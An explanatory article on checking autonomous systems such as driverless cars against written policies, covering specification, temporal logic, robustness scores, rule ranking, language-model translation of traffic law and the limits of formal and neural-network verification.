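# Testing and auditing autonomous systems against the policies they are meant to follow

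## The steps from a written policy to a robot's behaviour

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its actions with little or no human supervision. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and others include delivery drones, care robots and some weapons. People write rules for these machines, such as traffic laws, safety limits or the orders for a military mission, and then need to check whether the machines follow them. Testers put a system into chosen situations and watch what it does, while auditors examine the records of what it has already done. Both need to know which steps between a written rule and the machine's behaviour can fail, because the fix depends on which step failed.

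Here, *policy* always means the rule or set of rules that people have written for the system to carry out. Roboticists also use the word for a learned controller, which is software trained to turn observations into movements. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral thesis on robots that take instructions in ordinary language, uses "learned policies" in that sense.

### From an aim to a specification

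Consider one rule, which holds in some form in every US state: stop for a school bus with its signals on, and stay stopped.

The rule's aim is to protect children, who often cross the road as they get on or off the bus and whom drivers may not see in time. The federal equipment standard for the stop arm, the red octagonal sign that swings out from the left side of the bus, appears in the eCFR as *Standard No. 131; School bus pedestrian safety devices*. Its stated purpose is to reduce deaths and injuries by making it less likely that vehicles pass a stopped bus and strike people near it. Problems can arise even at this step, because lawmakers may overlook a danger or want two things that conflict, such as safe children and moving traffic.

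The written policy comes next. Under the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*, a driver approaching from either direction must stop before reaching the bus if its visual signal is on. The driver must then wait until the bus moves off, the bus driver waves the car on, or the signal is turned off. One exception is that a driver need not stop for a bus on a separate roadway, though a left-turn lane between the two directions does not make them separate roadways.

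A written policy can fail to achieve its purpose, and two versions of it can conflict. *School Bus Safety*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, tells drivers stopped for a school bus to wait until the lights stop flashing, the arm is back in and the bus begins to move. In Texas, any one of the three is enough. A car that sets off when the lights stop flashing, while the bus is still stationary, obeys the Texas statute but not the federal advice. Somebody has to decide which text counts as the policy before anyone can check a car against it.

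Engineers then need a *specification*, a precise restatement of the policy against which they can check a program or a record. Each numbered statement in it is a *requirement*. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) points out that restating traffic rules is hard because they are written for people, who can fill in exceptions and settle conflicts from context. It gives the example of a British rule that drivers should return to the left promptly after overtaking, without cutting in on the vehicle they have passed. To follow this rule, a program needs a specific distance in metres. Many specifications use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens.

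Precision is only part of the difficulty. A policy is about the world, whereas a specification can mention only what the machine is able to sense and control. The software engineer Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, wrote the relation between them as

E, S ⊢ R

where R is the condition that people want to hold in the world, S is the specification, and E is a set of facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. The sign in the middle means that R follows logically from E and S together. (Jackson calls R the requirement; here it is what the policy demands.) For the school bus, R might be that the car stands still as long as the signals are on. S might be that the program holds the brakes whenever the camera images contain a stopped bus with flashing red lamps. E then has to include at least two facts: that flashing lamps on a real bus show up in the images, and that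 held brakes keep the car still. If either is false, the program can satisfy S perfectly and the car can still break the rule.

False assumptions of this sort are easy to make. The federal standard requires the stop arm to extend automatically whenever the red lamps are on, so an engineer might think it safe for a car to check only for the arm. But the same standard allows a switch, within the bus driver's reach, that keeps the arm in. A car with that specification could drive past a bus with its lamps flashing, even though its code implemented the specification correctly. Jackson's own example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator was wired to the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, so it showed only the state of the magnet. Jackson counts this false indication among the contributory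 causes of the accident.

Jackson also argues that a specification must break down into two kinds of statement: instructions to cause an event within a certain time whenever some condition holds, and instructions not to permit an event whenever some condition holds. The school bus rule contains one of each, since the car must stop and then must not set off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo robotaxis in the autumn of 2025 stopped but then failed to wait.

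### Inside the control program

Engineers then design the system from the specification. They decide which part will recognise the bus, which part will keep the car waiting, and which goal takes priority when the duty to wait conflicts with another, such as not blocking the road. A design can fail by omitting information needed to apply a rule. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a Chinese national competition in which 20 driving systems from research institutions drove on real roads among virtual traffic, while a monitoring program compared their paths with the law. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings. The paper's explanation is that many of the systems treat other road users mainly as physical objects with a position and a size, and hold no information about who has the right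 of way. This is an inference from how the cars moved, since the monitor did not examine their software, but it would explain the pattern. A program that represents a school bus only as a large object can avoid hitting it, but lacks the information it needs to wait when the bus's lamps require it.

The *control program* is all the software that turns sensor readings into actions. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical control program as a pipeline of four modules. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning picks the car's own path, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. At a school bus, perception has to report a stopped bus with its signals on. This takes more than one image, because the lamps on a stop arm may flash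 as slowly as once a second and a single image cannot show whether a lamp is flashing or steady. Prediction should allow for a child stepping out, planning should stop the car short of the bus and keep it there, and control should hold the brakes. An error in one module affects the modules after it, so if perception labels the bus a lorry, the car will drive past it even if the planner works correctly.

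Some or all of these modules may be *learned components*, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written instructions. Engineers show the component many examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs are close to the desired ones. In the extreme case, a single learned module replaces the whole pipeline. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) finds these "end-to-end" systems simpler but notes that they are very hard for people to interpret. Companies differ on how much of the pipeline to replace this way. Waymo (2026) describes a mixed system that uses fast processing of combined sensor data for moment-to-moment control and a slower model, trained on both images and language, to reason about unusual scenes. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president with an obvious commercial interest in the question, told the news site Axios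 that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems brings risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

Hand-written code goes wrong through bugs, which an engineer can in principle find by reading it. A learned component may never have been given the rule at all. According to *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a set of tests for obedience to traffic signs, planners that learn from data do not have traffic regulations in their training objective. They learn to follow the law only to the extent that their training examples follow it.

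*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a driving model that was trained to imitate expert demonstrations and then scored rule by rule. The model complied with a rule about safe speed in 98.4 to 100 per cent of cases on wet roads, on bends, in poor visibility and in several other conditions, but in only 43.6 per cent of cases on icy roads. The paper attributes the gap to the demonstrations, which did not always obey the rule. Further training guided by the rules raised the icy-road figure to 100 per cent. The same training raised compliance with the rule on following distance by only about two to four points, from a starting range of 75 to 87 per cent, so including a rule in training does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

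After the program comes the action, which is a separate step because a command is not yet a movement. A car may slide on ice with its brakes fully on. Quartey makes the same point about a robot arm fetching a book: the command to close the gripper is not sufficient evidence that the robot is holding anything. People can also put the action wrong. Some driverless cars ask for remote assistance, which is information or advice from a distant human, and in January 2026 a remote assistant's mistaken answer preceded a car's passing a loading school bus in Austin, as NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) relates. (The NTSB is the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

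The outcome, the last step, is whether the children get across the road. It depends on the car, but also on the driver behind it, the children, and luck.

### Verification, validation, testing and audit

Engineers and regulators have four words for checking this chain, which everyday speech tends to run together.

| Activity | The question it answers | The evidence it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its specification? | Mathematical proofs, reviews of designs and code, test results |
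| Validation | Are the specification, and the system built to it, what people wanted? | The judgement of people who know the rule and its setting; trials in realistic use |
| Testing | What does the system do in this chosen situation? | Observed behaviour in simulation, on a track or on the road |
| Audit | Did the system follow the policy? | Logs, video, documents and outcomes, usually in the hands of someone other than the builder |

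Testing differs from the other three items in this list because it produces evidence that all of them can use. In *System-level verification*, guidance from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, testing in the real world or in simulation is the main way developers are expected to verify whole systems. Formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) is treated as an alternative.

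Verification, however thorough, cannot show that the specification itself is wrong. As Quartey observes, a plan can satisfy a specification that misrepresents the instruction. If an engineer wrote "arm" where the law has "visual signal", every test drawn from that specification will contain the same mistake. Validation should catch it, perhaps because a school bus driver reads the document and mentions the switch. An audit can catch it too, because the auditor compares what the car did with the policy itself. To find the faulty requirement, the auditor then needs traceability, the ability to follow a rule forward to the code, data and tests that carry it out, and to follow each of these back to the rule.

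### Following the rule and doing no harm

Suppose a driverless car in Texas stops for a school bus on an otherwise empty street. The last child climbs aboard. The bus has not moved and its lamps are still flashing, but the car's sensors detect nobody on foot within thirty metres, and after five seconds the car passes at walking pace. Nobody is harmed. The engineers had written that the car must "remain stopped until no pedestrian has been within thirty metres for five seconds".

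The program matched its specification exactly, but the car's behaviour broke the policy because none of the three events in the Texas statute had occurred. The outcome was harmless. Each of these three findings can be true or false regardless of the others. If the car had waited as the law demands, an inattentive driver might have run into the back of it, and people would have been hurt even though the car followed the policy. A car with a bug that makes it ignore the lamps could still follow the policy by luck, if it were stuck behind a lorry until the bus drove off, but it might break the policy at the next bus.

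Something close to the invented case happened in October 2020, when Tesla sent some of its cars a "rolling stop" function that let them pass through all-way stop intersections at up to 5.6 miles per hour without halting. Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions that all had to hold first, including that the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and had sufficient visibility. The function was designed to let cars run stop signs, and it worked as designed. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries from it, but recalled 53,822 vehicles to switch it off. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, responded that "there were no safety issues" (Claims Journal, 2022). His response was about harm, whereas the complaint was that the cars broke a rule and that doing so might raise the risk of a collision.

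A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The rule is meant to protect a child who steps out at the wrong moment, but on most mornings no child does, so even a dangerous habit usually injures no one.

In other cases, keeping the rule causes the harm. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of research on lawful driving, gives the example of a car that can lessen an unavoidable crash only by swerving into the wrong lane. A human driver might plead necessity, the legal defence that breaking a rule prevented something worse. Some researchers therefore write such exceptions into the specification, so that the car's log can record the swerve as a breach of the lane rule that an emergency exception permitted. An auditor can accept the swerve if the exception is part of the policy. Tesla's seven conditions look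 somewhat like an exception too, but Tesla wrote them, and the Texas code lets a driver enter an intersection with a stop sign only "after stopping".

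## Turning a written policy into rules that can be checked

Before anyone can check a car against a traffic law, someone has to define the words in each rule using data that a sensor or a map can supply. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) does this for part of Germany's road traffic regulations. It covers passenger cars on dual carriageways, such as motorways, and leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and road signs.

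### From a statute to a formula

Their procedure has three steps. First, split the rule into a premise, which states when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must then do. Second, collect the exceptions, which may stand in other paragraphs of the law, and add the negation of each one to the premise. Third, break the premise and the conclusion down into simple terms that are either true or false at any given moment. The result always has the same shape:

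always (premise → conclusion)

The arrow means "implies", so at every moment when the premise holds, the conclusion must hold too.

The rule that drivers may overtake only on the left has no premise, so it begins as "always: do not overtake on the right". Elsewhere the regulations let drivers pass on the right in a lane that diverges from the carriageway, in an acceleration lane, in dense traffic, and in built-up areas except on motorways. With these exceptions added, the premise reads: the car is not in a diverging lane, and not in an acceleration lane, and traffic is not dense, and (the car is outside a built-up area or on a motorway). Without the brackets, the usual order of logical operations would make the rule apply on every motorway, however dense the traffic. Another exception, for deceleration lanes beside slow traffic, appears in the paper's legal analysis but not in its formula.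 The dense-traffic exception may cover most of the same cases, but a reviewer would notice the omission only by comparing the formula with the statute line by line.

The conclusion must also be made precise, because the regulations never define overtaking. German courts have held that passing another vehicle counts as overtaking even without a lane change. Overtaking on the right therefore becomes a sequence in which the car is behind another vehicle, then to its right, then in front of it.

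Each term now needs a measurement, and the law gives less guidance on this. A driver may overtake only "at a speed substantially higher" than that of the other vehicle. A court had set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they found no other. Several exceptions depend on "dense traffic", which the law doesn't quantify, so they defined it as eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. Drivers must also move back to the right "as soon as possible" after overtaking. Esterle and colleagues turned this into a ban on moving back before there is a safe distance to the vehicle behind, so a car that never moves back would comply.

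Measurement cannot resolve a contradiction in the law. When a lane ends in Germany, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in one at a time, which is called a zipper merge. But on motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, and the regulations make no exception for zipper merges. The paper calls for lawmakers to clarify the point. Courts often divide the blame after a collision during a zipper merge.

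Esterle and colleagues then ran six of their formulas on recordings of human drivers at a merge in Germany and another in China. About 1 per cent of the vehicles at the German site broke the zipper rule, as did more than 2 per cent at the Chinese site, where German law does not apply. German drivers were too close to the vehicle in front about 8 per cent of the time, and Chinese drivers about 4 per cent. At both sites, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind.

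The recordings were partly a check on the formulas, since a violation rate near 100 per cent would probably mean that the formula was wrong. They helped expose errors in the definitions of terms. Rates like 8 per cent are harder to interpret. An earlier study found far fewer breaches of the safe-distance rule because its formula did not allow for the driver's reaction time, which Esterle and colleagues set at one second. The statute requires only enough distance to stop safely if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. It does not specify a reaction time, so the measured violation rate among German drivers depends on the value chosen for the formula.

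### Always, eventually and until

The word "always" in these formulas is an operator of temporal logic, the formal language introduced above. Three operators do most of the work:

- G, "globally" or always: G p is true if p holds at every moment from now on.
- F, "finally" or eventually: F p is true if p holds at one moment or more from now on.
- U, until: p U q is true if q holds at some moment, and p holds at every moment before it.

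In signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed and distance, each operator can have a time window. For example, F with the window [0, 5] means "at some point in the next five seconds".

The German procedure also works on the school bus rule in section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's code. The premise is that the car is approaching a school bus that has stopped for students and has its visual signal on. The premise also includes two exceptions, written as negations. A driver need not stop for a bus on a separate roadway or, on a controlled-access highway with separate roadways, for a bus in a loading zone where pedestrians may not cross. *Applies* means that the whole premise is true, and *meets* marks the first moment it becomes true. *Stopped* means that the car's speed is zero, and *released* means that one of the three events that end the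 duty to wait has occurred.

An engineer in a hurry might formalise the rule as "the car stops at some point":

(1) G (meets → F stopped)

A more careful engineer would write that the car, once stopped, stays stopped until its release:

(2) G ((applies and stopped) → (stopped U released))

This invented trace is a time-stamped record of a car that stops and then drives on too early. The bus never moves and its driver gives no sign, so the car must wait until the signal ends.

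| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed (m/s) | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Bus signal | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | off |

The car meets the bus at second 0 and is stationary at second 2, so it passes formula (1). At second 2 the rule applies and the car has stopped. Since the release comes at second 7, formula (2) requires the car to be stationary at every second from 2 to 6. The car is moving at second 5, so it fails formula (2).

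Formula (2) is not enough by itself, however. A car that drives straight past the bus is never stopped, so the premise of (2) is never true and the car passes. The specification needs one formula for each of the statute's two duties, to stop and then to wait. Formula (1) also needs repair, because "eventually" has no deadline and a halt at a red light two streets later would satisfy it. The statute requires the car to stop "before reaching the school bus", which suggests:

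(1′) G (meets → (not past the bus) U (stopped or released))

The statute does not say what a driver must do if the signal turns off while the car is still slowing down. The words "or released" settle this by letting the car carry on. That seems reasonable, but it is a legal judgement, and someone should record who made it.

Even "until" has more than one meaning. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) requires the first condition to still hold at the moment the second becomes true. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires the first condition only up to that moment, as in the list above. Under the stricter definition, a car that is already rolling at the instant the lamps go dark has broken the rule. Both definitions also require the second condition to occur eventually, so formula (2) is false if a recording ends while the car is still correctly waiting. To allow for this case,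 the engineer has to use a weaker "until" that permits waiting forever.

### Measuring by how much a rule is broken

Robustness measures how much a trace satisfies or breaks a rule, which a pass or fail result doesn't show. It is positive when the trace satisfies the rule and negative when the trace breaks it. For a simple condition, such as a gap of at least 10 metres between the car and the vehicle ahead, the margin at each moment is the gap minus 10 metres. If the condition must "always" hold, the robustness is the smallest margin in the trace, because one bad moment breaks the rule. If it must "eventually" hold, the robustness is the largest margin.

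| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 18 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 12 |
| Gap minus 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The robustness of "always keep a gap of at least 10 metres" on this trace is −2, so the car broke the rule by up to 2 metres. The robustness of "reach a gap of at least 10 metres at some point" would be 8. Engineers can also search for violations by changing a test scenario in ways that lower the robustness.

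Suppose a second car keeps a gap of 9 metres for all five seconds. Its robustness is −1, which is better than the first car's −2. But if the shortfalls are added up, the first car has 2 and the second has 5, so the order reverses. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *ScenicRules* when they wrote violation scores for 19 driving rules. Their default score for the gap between vehicles uses the single worst moment. They also supply an alternative that adds up all the shortfalls, which counts more heavily against a car that is always slightly too close.

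Their rule about staying on the drivable part of the road needed a different correction. They first measured the area of the car that lay outside the road, but that area stops growing once the whole car is outside, however far it goes, so they added a term for distance. Decisions like these belong in the specification because they determine which of two bad drives counts as worse.

### When two rules conflict

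Robustness doesn't help compare a breach of 2 metres with a breach of 2 km/h, yet cars often have to choose between breaches. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane when a scooter rider fell onto the road ahead, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Most people would accept the Waymo's reason for leaving its lane but not the Tesla's. A checking program can apply that distinction only if the specification contains it.

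One way to include it is to rank the rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the "rulebook" for nuTonomy's driverless cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, and each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks that rule. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) specifies that one outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranking rule. The Waymo swerve does worse on lane-keeping but better on avoiding collisions, which ranks higher, so the swerve is the better outcome.

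The order need not be complete. Two rules may be equally important, or the rulebook's writers may have chosen not to compare them, in which case the rulebook sometimes does not determine which behavior is better. Driving benchmarks more often multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Enough small gains in comfort and progress could then, in principle, outweigh a collision.

Chang and colleagues use a version that yields a single number without this defect. Each rule has a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. In their example of four rules, the top rule weighs 2³ = 8, the next 2² = 4, and the bottom two 1 each. Breaking the top rule and one of the bottom two gives a total of 9. Breaking all three lower rules gives 6, which is less than the 8 for breaking the top rule alone, so no combination of lesser faults can equal a breach of the top rule. However,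 the total doesn't reflect how serious each breach is, so a slight touch and a high-speed crash both add 8.

Somebody still has to choose the order. Chang and colleagues report that theirs agrees well with a public collection of human preferences between pairs of driving paths. This is some evidence that their order is sensible, though what people prefer may differ from what the law requires. For the German zipper merge, engineers could rank the merge above right of way, but they would be making a decision that lawmakers have not made.

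Sometimes the ranking already exists but isn't written down in one place. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) analysed all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and turned those that matter for a driverless car into 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language based on facts and logical rules. They noticed an implicit hierarchy in which a police officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the everyday rules. The Code also separates "must", which has the force of law, from "should", which does not. Their program labels each action "must" or "should", but it does not encode the hierarchy or check whether two actions conflict, and it leaves the choice of action to the car.

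A conflict that nobody knows about is worse than one with no agreed answer, and software can look for these before the system runs. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, built a tool for what they call SLEEC rules, after the initials of those five kinds of norm. Lawyers and ethicists write the rules in a restricted English with "when", "then", "within" and "unless". Two of the rules for a firefighting drone run roughly as follows:

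- When the alarm sounds, do not go home within 5 minutes.
- When the battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 °C, go home within 1 minute.

Each rule makes sense alone. The first keeps the drone away from the operators at its base while its alarm is sounding, and the second saves the drone for later work if there is no fire nearby. The tool converts each rule into a model of the sequences of events it allows, runs two models together, and searches for a point at which nothing further can happen. It found such a point when it ran these two rules together. The battery becomes critical at 20 °C, and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds the minute is up, and the second rule requires the drone to go home while the first forbids it.

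For the drone, the tool reported eight conflicting pairs among 17 rules, and 22 pairs in which one rule made the other redundant. For a robot that helps people to dress, it reported three conflicts and six redundancies among 21 rules. The experts who had written the rules agreed that all of these were real problems. They removed, merged or rewrote rules until nine were left for the drone and 16 for the dressing robot. Some of the problems in the dressing robot's rules were superficial, arising because experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's abilities. The tool compares rules only two at a time, which keeps the computation manageable, but it could miss a conflict that arises only among three.

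### Letting language models do the translation

Formalising rules by hand is slow, and laws change, so researchers have tried giving the job to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely depending on the difficulty of the text and what happens after the first attempt.

In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1, now an old model, to translate 20 difficult rules into Prolog, and people judged the results. German courts had derived all 20 rules from a single road marking, the solid white line. With 19 worked examples, the model got 12 rules right. It got 11 right when the rules were given in simplified, more regular English, and 15 when the instructions made it first identify who must do what, then describe the road scene, and only then write the logic. Even the best result had a quarter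 of the rules wrong, and with only 20 rules the difference between 12 and 15 could easily be chance.

One translation of a rule about a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left changed the "or" to "and". No method captured the rule that a driver must not begin to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. Standard Prolog also has no temporal operators, so the translations tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent prohibition.

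Ye and Yin worked with easier sentences and newer models. Experts wrote 500 requirements for driver assistance, warehouse vehicles, drones and smart homes, and seven models translated them into signal temporal logic. The best models were right about 89 per cent of the time at the first attempt, and a newer generation did no better. Ye and Yin attribute this to people often leaving thresholds and time limits out of the requirements.

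Their remedy is to translate each formula back into ordinary English and show it to the user, who accepts it or says what is wrong. One user asked for a blind to "remain closed for the next 5 minutes". The model wrote F where it should have written G, so the back-translation read that the blind would be closed at some point within 300 seconds. The user objected, and the model's second attempt was correct. This is the same mistake as in formula (1) for the school bus, and it is much easier to see in English than in symbols.

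With this loop, the four strongest models reached between 98.0 and 99.2 per cent. Another language model played the user in that test, but human experts then examined 634 of the accepted formulas and found 629 correct. The content of the corrections mattered, because one of the strongest models stayed at about 90 per cent when it was only told to try again. A much weaker model improved only from 6.8 to 7.8 per cent. A somewhat larger one failed on a request with four linked conditions for a food-delivery robot. It fixed the first condition, then repeated the same incomplete formula until its ten attempts ran out.

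The method would probably do worse at translating law than it did in this test. Each requirement in the test is a sentence or two long, while the exceptions to a traffic rule may be scattered over several paragraphs. Users can also correct a formula because they know what they meant. Nobody at a car company has that knowledge of the Texas statute, so a lawyer would have to check the back-translation against the text.

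Finding the right paragraphs is also a source of error. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, the study behind the Chinese competition described earlier, divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and used a small model to identify the road situations each one covers. With a plain prompt, the model found 96 per cent of the situations that applied, but only 19 per cent of the situations it named were correct. For instance, it linked provisions that mention traffic lights to intersections even when the text did not mention an intersection. After training on a structured list of road situations, it found 95 per cent of those that applied, and 76 per cent of those it named were correct.

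The same study then had the model state what a car must and must not do in each situation. Its answers scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.23 and 0.15 with a plain prompt. But the score measures how many words an answer shares with one written by people, so an answer can score high even if one wrong word reverses its meaning.

It is better to compare translated formulas by meaning than by wording. *LTLGuard* (2026), a system for small language models, counts a formula as correct if it is logically equivalent to the expected one, even if it is written differently. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) deals with requirements that have several valid readings, and counts a translation as an exact match only if it gives all of them. Both tests need a correct formula to compare with, which doesn't exist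 for a newly passed law.

Without a correct formula, engineers have to combine weaker checks. They can read a back-translation and search for conflicts with existing rules. They can also run the formula on ordinary driving, as Esterle and colleagues did, and on short invented traces for which everyone agrees on the answer, like the car that stops for the bus and drives on. Arithmetic is best left to ordinary software. For example, "within half an hour, above 10,000 ft and at 200 knots" has to become 1,800 seconds, 3,048 metres and 102.89 metres per second, and Ye and colleagues have their model pass such conversions to a calculator.

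### Words that the law leaves open

One objection to turning a written policy into checkable rules is that some legal language is vague on purpose. Zin and colleagues acknowledge that legal drafters choose terms such as "reasonable distance" and "due care" so that courts can fit them to the circumstances. Under the Texas code, a driver turning left must yield to an oncoming vehicle that is close enough "to be an immediate hazard", which depends on speed, visibility and the state of the road. Another rule in the code depends on the outcome, so no distance in metres could reproduce it. If a driver who had to stop and yield at an intersection then collides with the other vehicle, the driver is presumed not to have yielded.

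One response is to keep the vague word in the formula. The model in Zin and colleagues' study did this when it wrote a condition called "safe distance" and gave no number. Collenette and colleagues deliberately did something similar in their Prolog rules, where "visibility seriously reduced" is a belief that the car reports, and the rule about headlights follows from it. This is faithful to the text and lets the same rules work for cars with different sensors. But a car that turns left across traffic has to act on some threshold, whether an engineer set it or a component learned it from examples. Leaving the threshold out of the specification moves the decision into the perception software, where an auditor will have more trouble finding it.

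The case for writing down a number therefore seems stronger for machines that must act within a second, provided that people treat the number as an interpretation of the law that a court or regulator can overrule. The 10 km/h figure for overtaking came about in this way. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a project in which legal experts review the formal rules so that any thresholds the engineers introduce are legally defensible. The Highway Code itself has a compromise, describing visibility as seriously reduced "generally when you cannot see for more than 100 metres".

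An audit can be more flexible than a car. Auditors could set two thresholds instead of one, so that a monitoring program passes every gap above the higher threshold, fails every gap below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. The car has to act before a person could review the gap, so its builder should design for the higher threshold. Some robots take their rules in plain language instead of formulas, which raises other problems.

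## Why a control program is hard to prove faithful to its policy

With a formula such as (2) in hand, engineers can drive a car up to a few hundred school buses and watch whether it waits. Each test yields one trace. A proof has to cover all possible traces at once, by establishing this statement:

every trace that the program can produce in its environment satisfies the specification

"Every trace" covers every position of the bus, every moment the lamps might change, everything the other drivers might do, and all the sensor noise. A single bad trace makes the statement false. A proof can still be worth the effort for machines that could hurt people. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue in their survey of the field, *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that an autonomous robot is correct.

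A proof requires mathematical descriptions of the program, the specification and the environment. Engineers already have the program, although a learned component is mostly a very long list of numbers. They can write the specification as a set of formulas, but they have to describe the environment from scratch.

### No procedure works for every program

No procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This result is known as Rice's theorem, published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953. It means that no tool can take any program and any specification and always determine correctly whether the program meets the specification.

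A car might wait correctly at the bus while running a calculation in the background, and release its brakes if the calculation ever ends. The car follows the rule only if the calculation goes on forever. A tool that could check every such car could therefore tell whether any given calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

Cars and robots are also "hybrid systems", which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. A car's speed and position change smoothly while its software jumps between modes such as cruising, braking and waiting. No procedure can decide for every hybrid system whether it ever reaches an unsafe state, because even fairly simple ones can imitate a computer by storing information in their continuous quantities.

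These theorems are about all programs at once, so engineers can still prove things about one particular program. Verification tools work within the theorems' limits by accepting only certain kinds of program, requiring a person's help, or sometimes returning "unknown". A real computer also has finite memory, so in principle a tool could check its possible states one by one.

A control program can have too many states to check one by one. A program with 100 yes/no variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. Model checkers, programs that explore every state of a model, handle large groups of states together, but the number of states often still grows too large for them. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, describe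 an earlier project in which their model checker could not verify an inspection rover's route planner on any grid larger than 4 by 4. The team switched to a method that proves the same properties for grids of any size, but they had to apply it to a simplified version of the planner, which may have reduced accuracy.

### Neural networks

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once we know which neurons output their total and which output zero, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ such patterns. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking these networks is NP-complete even for simple properties, so no known method is fast on all of them.

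A verification query gives a range for each input and a condition on the output. The tool then proves that the condition holds for every input in those ranges, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how seven tools did on networks of very different sizes. These are some of the results of the overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN:

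| Network's task | Parameters (adjustable numbers) | Inputs | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Recognising indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Sorting photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and fewer than half of the teams voted to include it in the main ranking. Vision transformers, a newer design used in many current image models, were even harder to check. The people who proposed them for the competition had to cut them down to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters to make checking possible. These smaller versions label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Driving models that combine vision and language can have billions of parameters.

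Size is only part of the difficulty, because the queries are also narrow. The near-perfect result on indoor objects concerns whether the label stays the same when the camera moves very slightly, such as by a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a robot's camera shakes.

Rounding is a further problem because computers do not all round their arithmetic in the same way. The organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, the second time accepting counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth. The number of wrong or unsupported verdicts rose from 7 to 58, excluding one tool that samples inputs and offers no proof. A mathematical proof about a network may therefore not hold exactly when the network runs on the car's own chip.

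A traffic rule governs how the car moves, and the network's output is only one cause of that movement. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools analysed a network together with the machine it controls. One problem used a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The car follows another at about 30 metres per second, and the car in front suddenly slows. The gap must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds, which comes to 52 metres at that speed.

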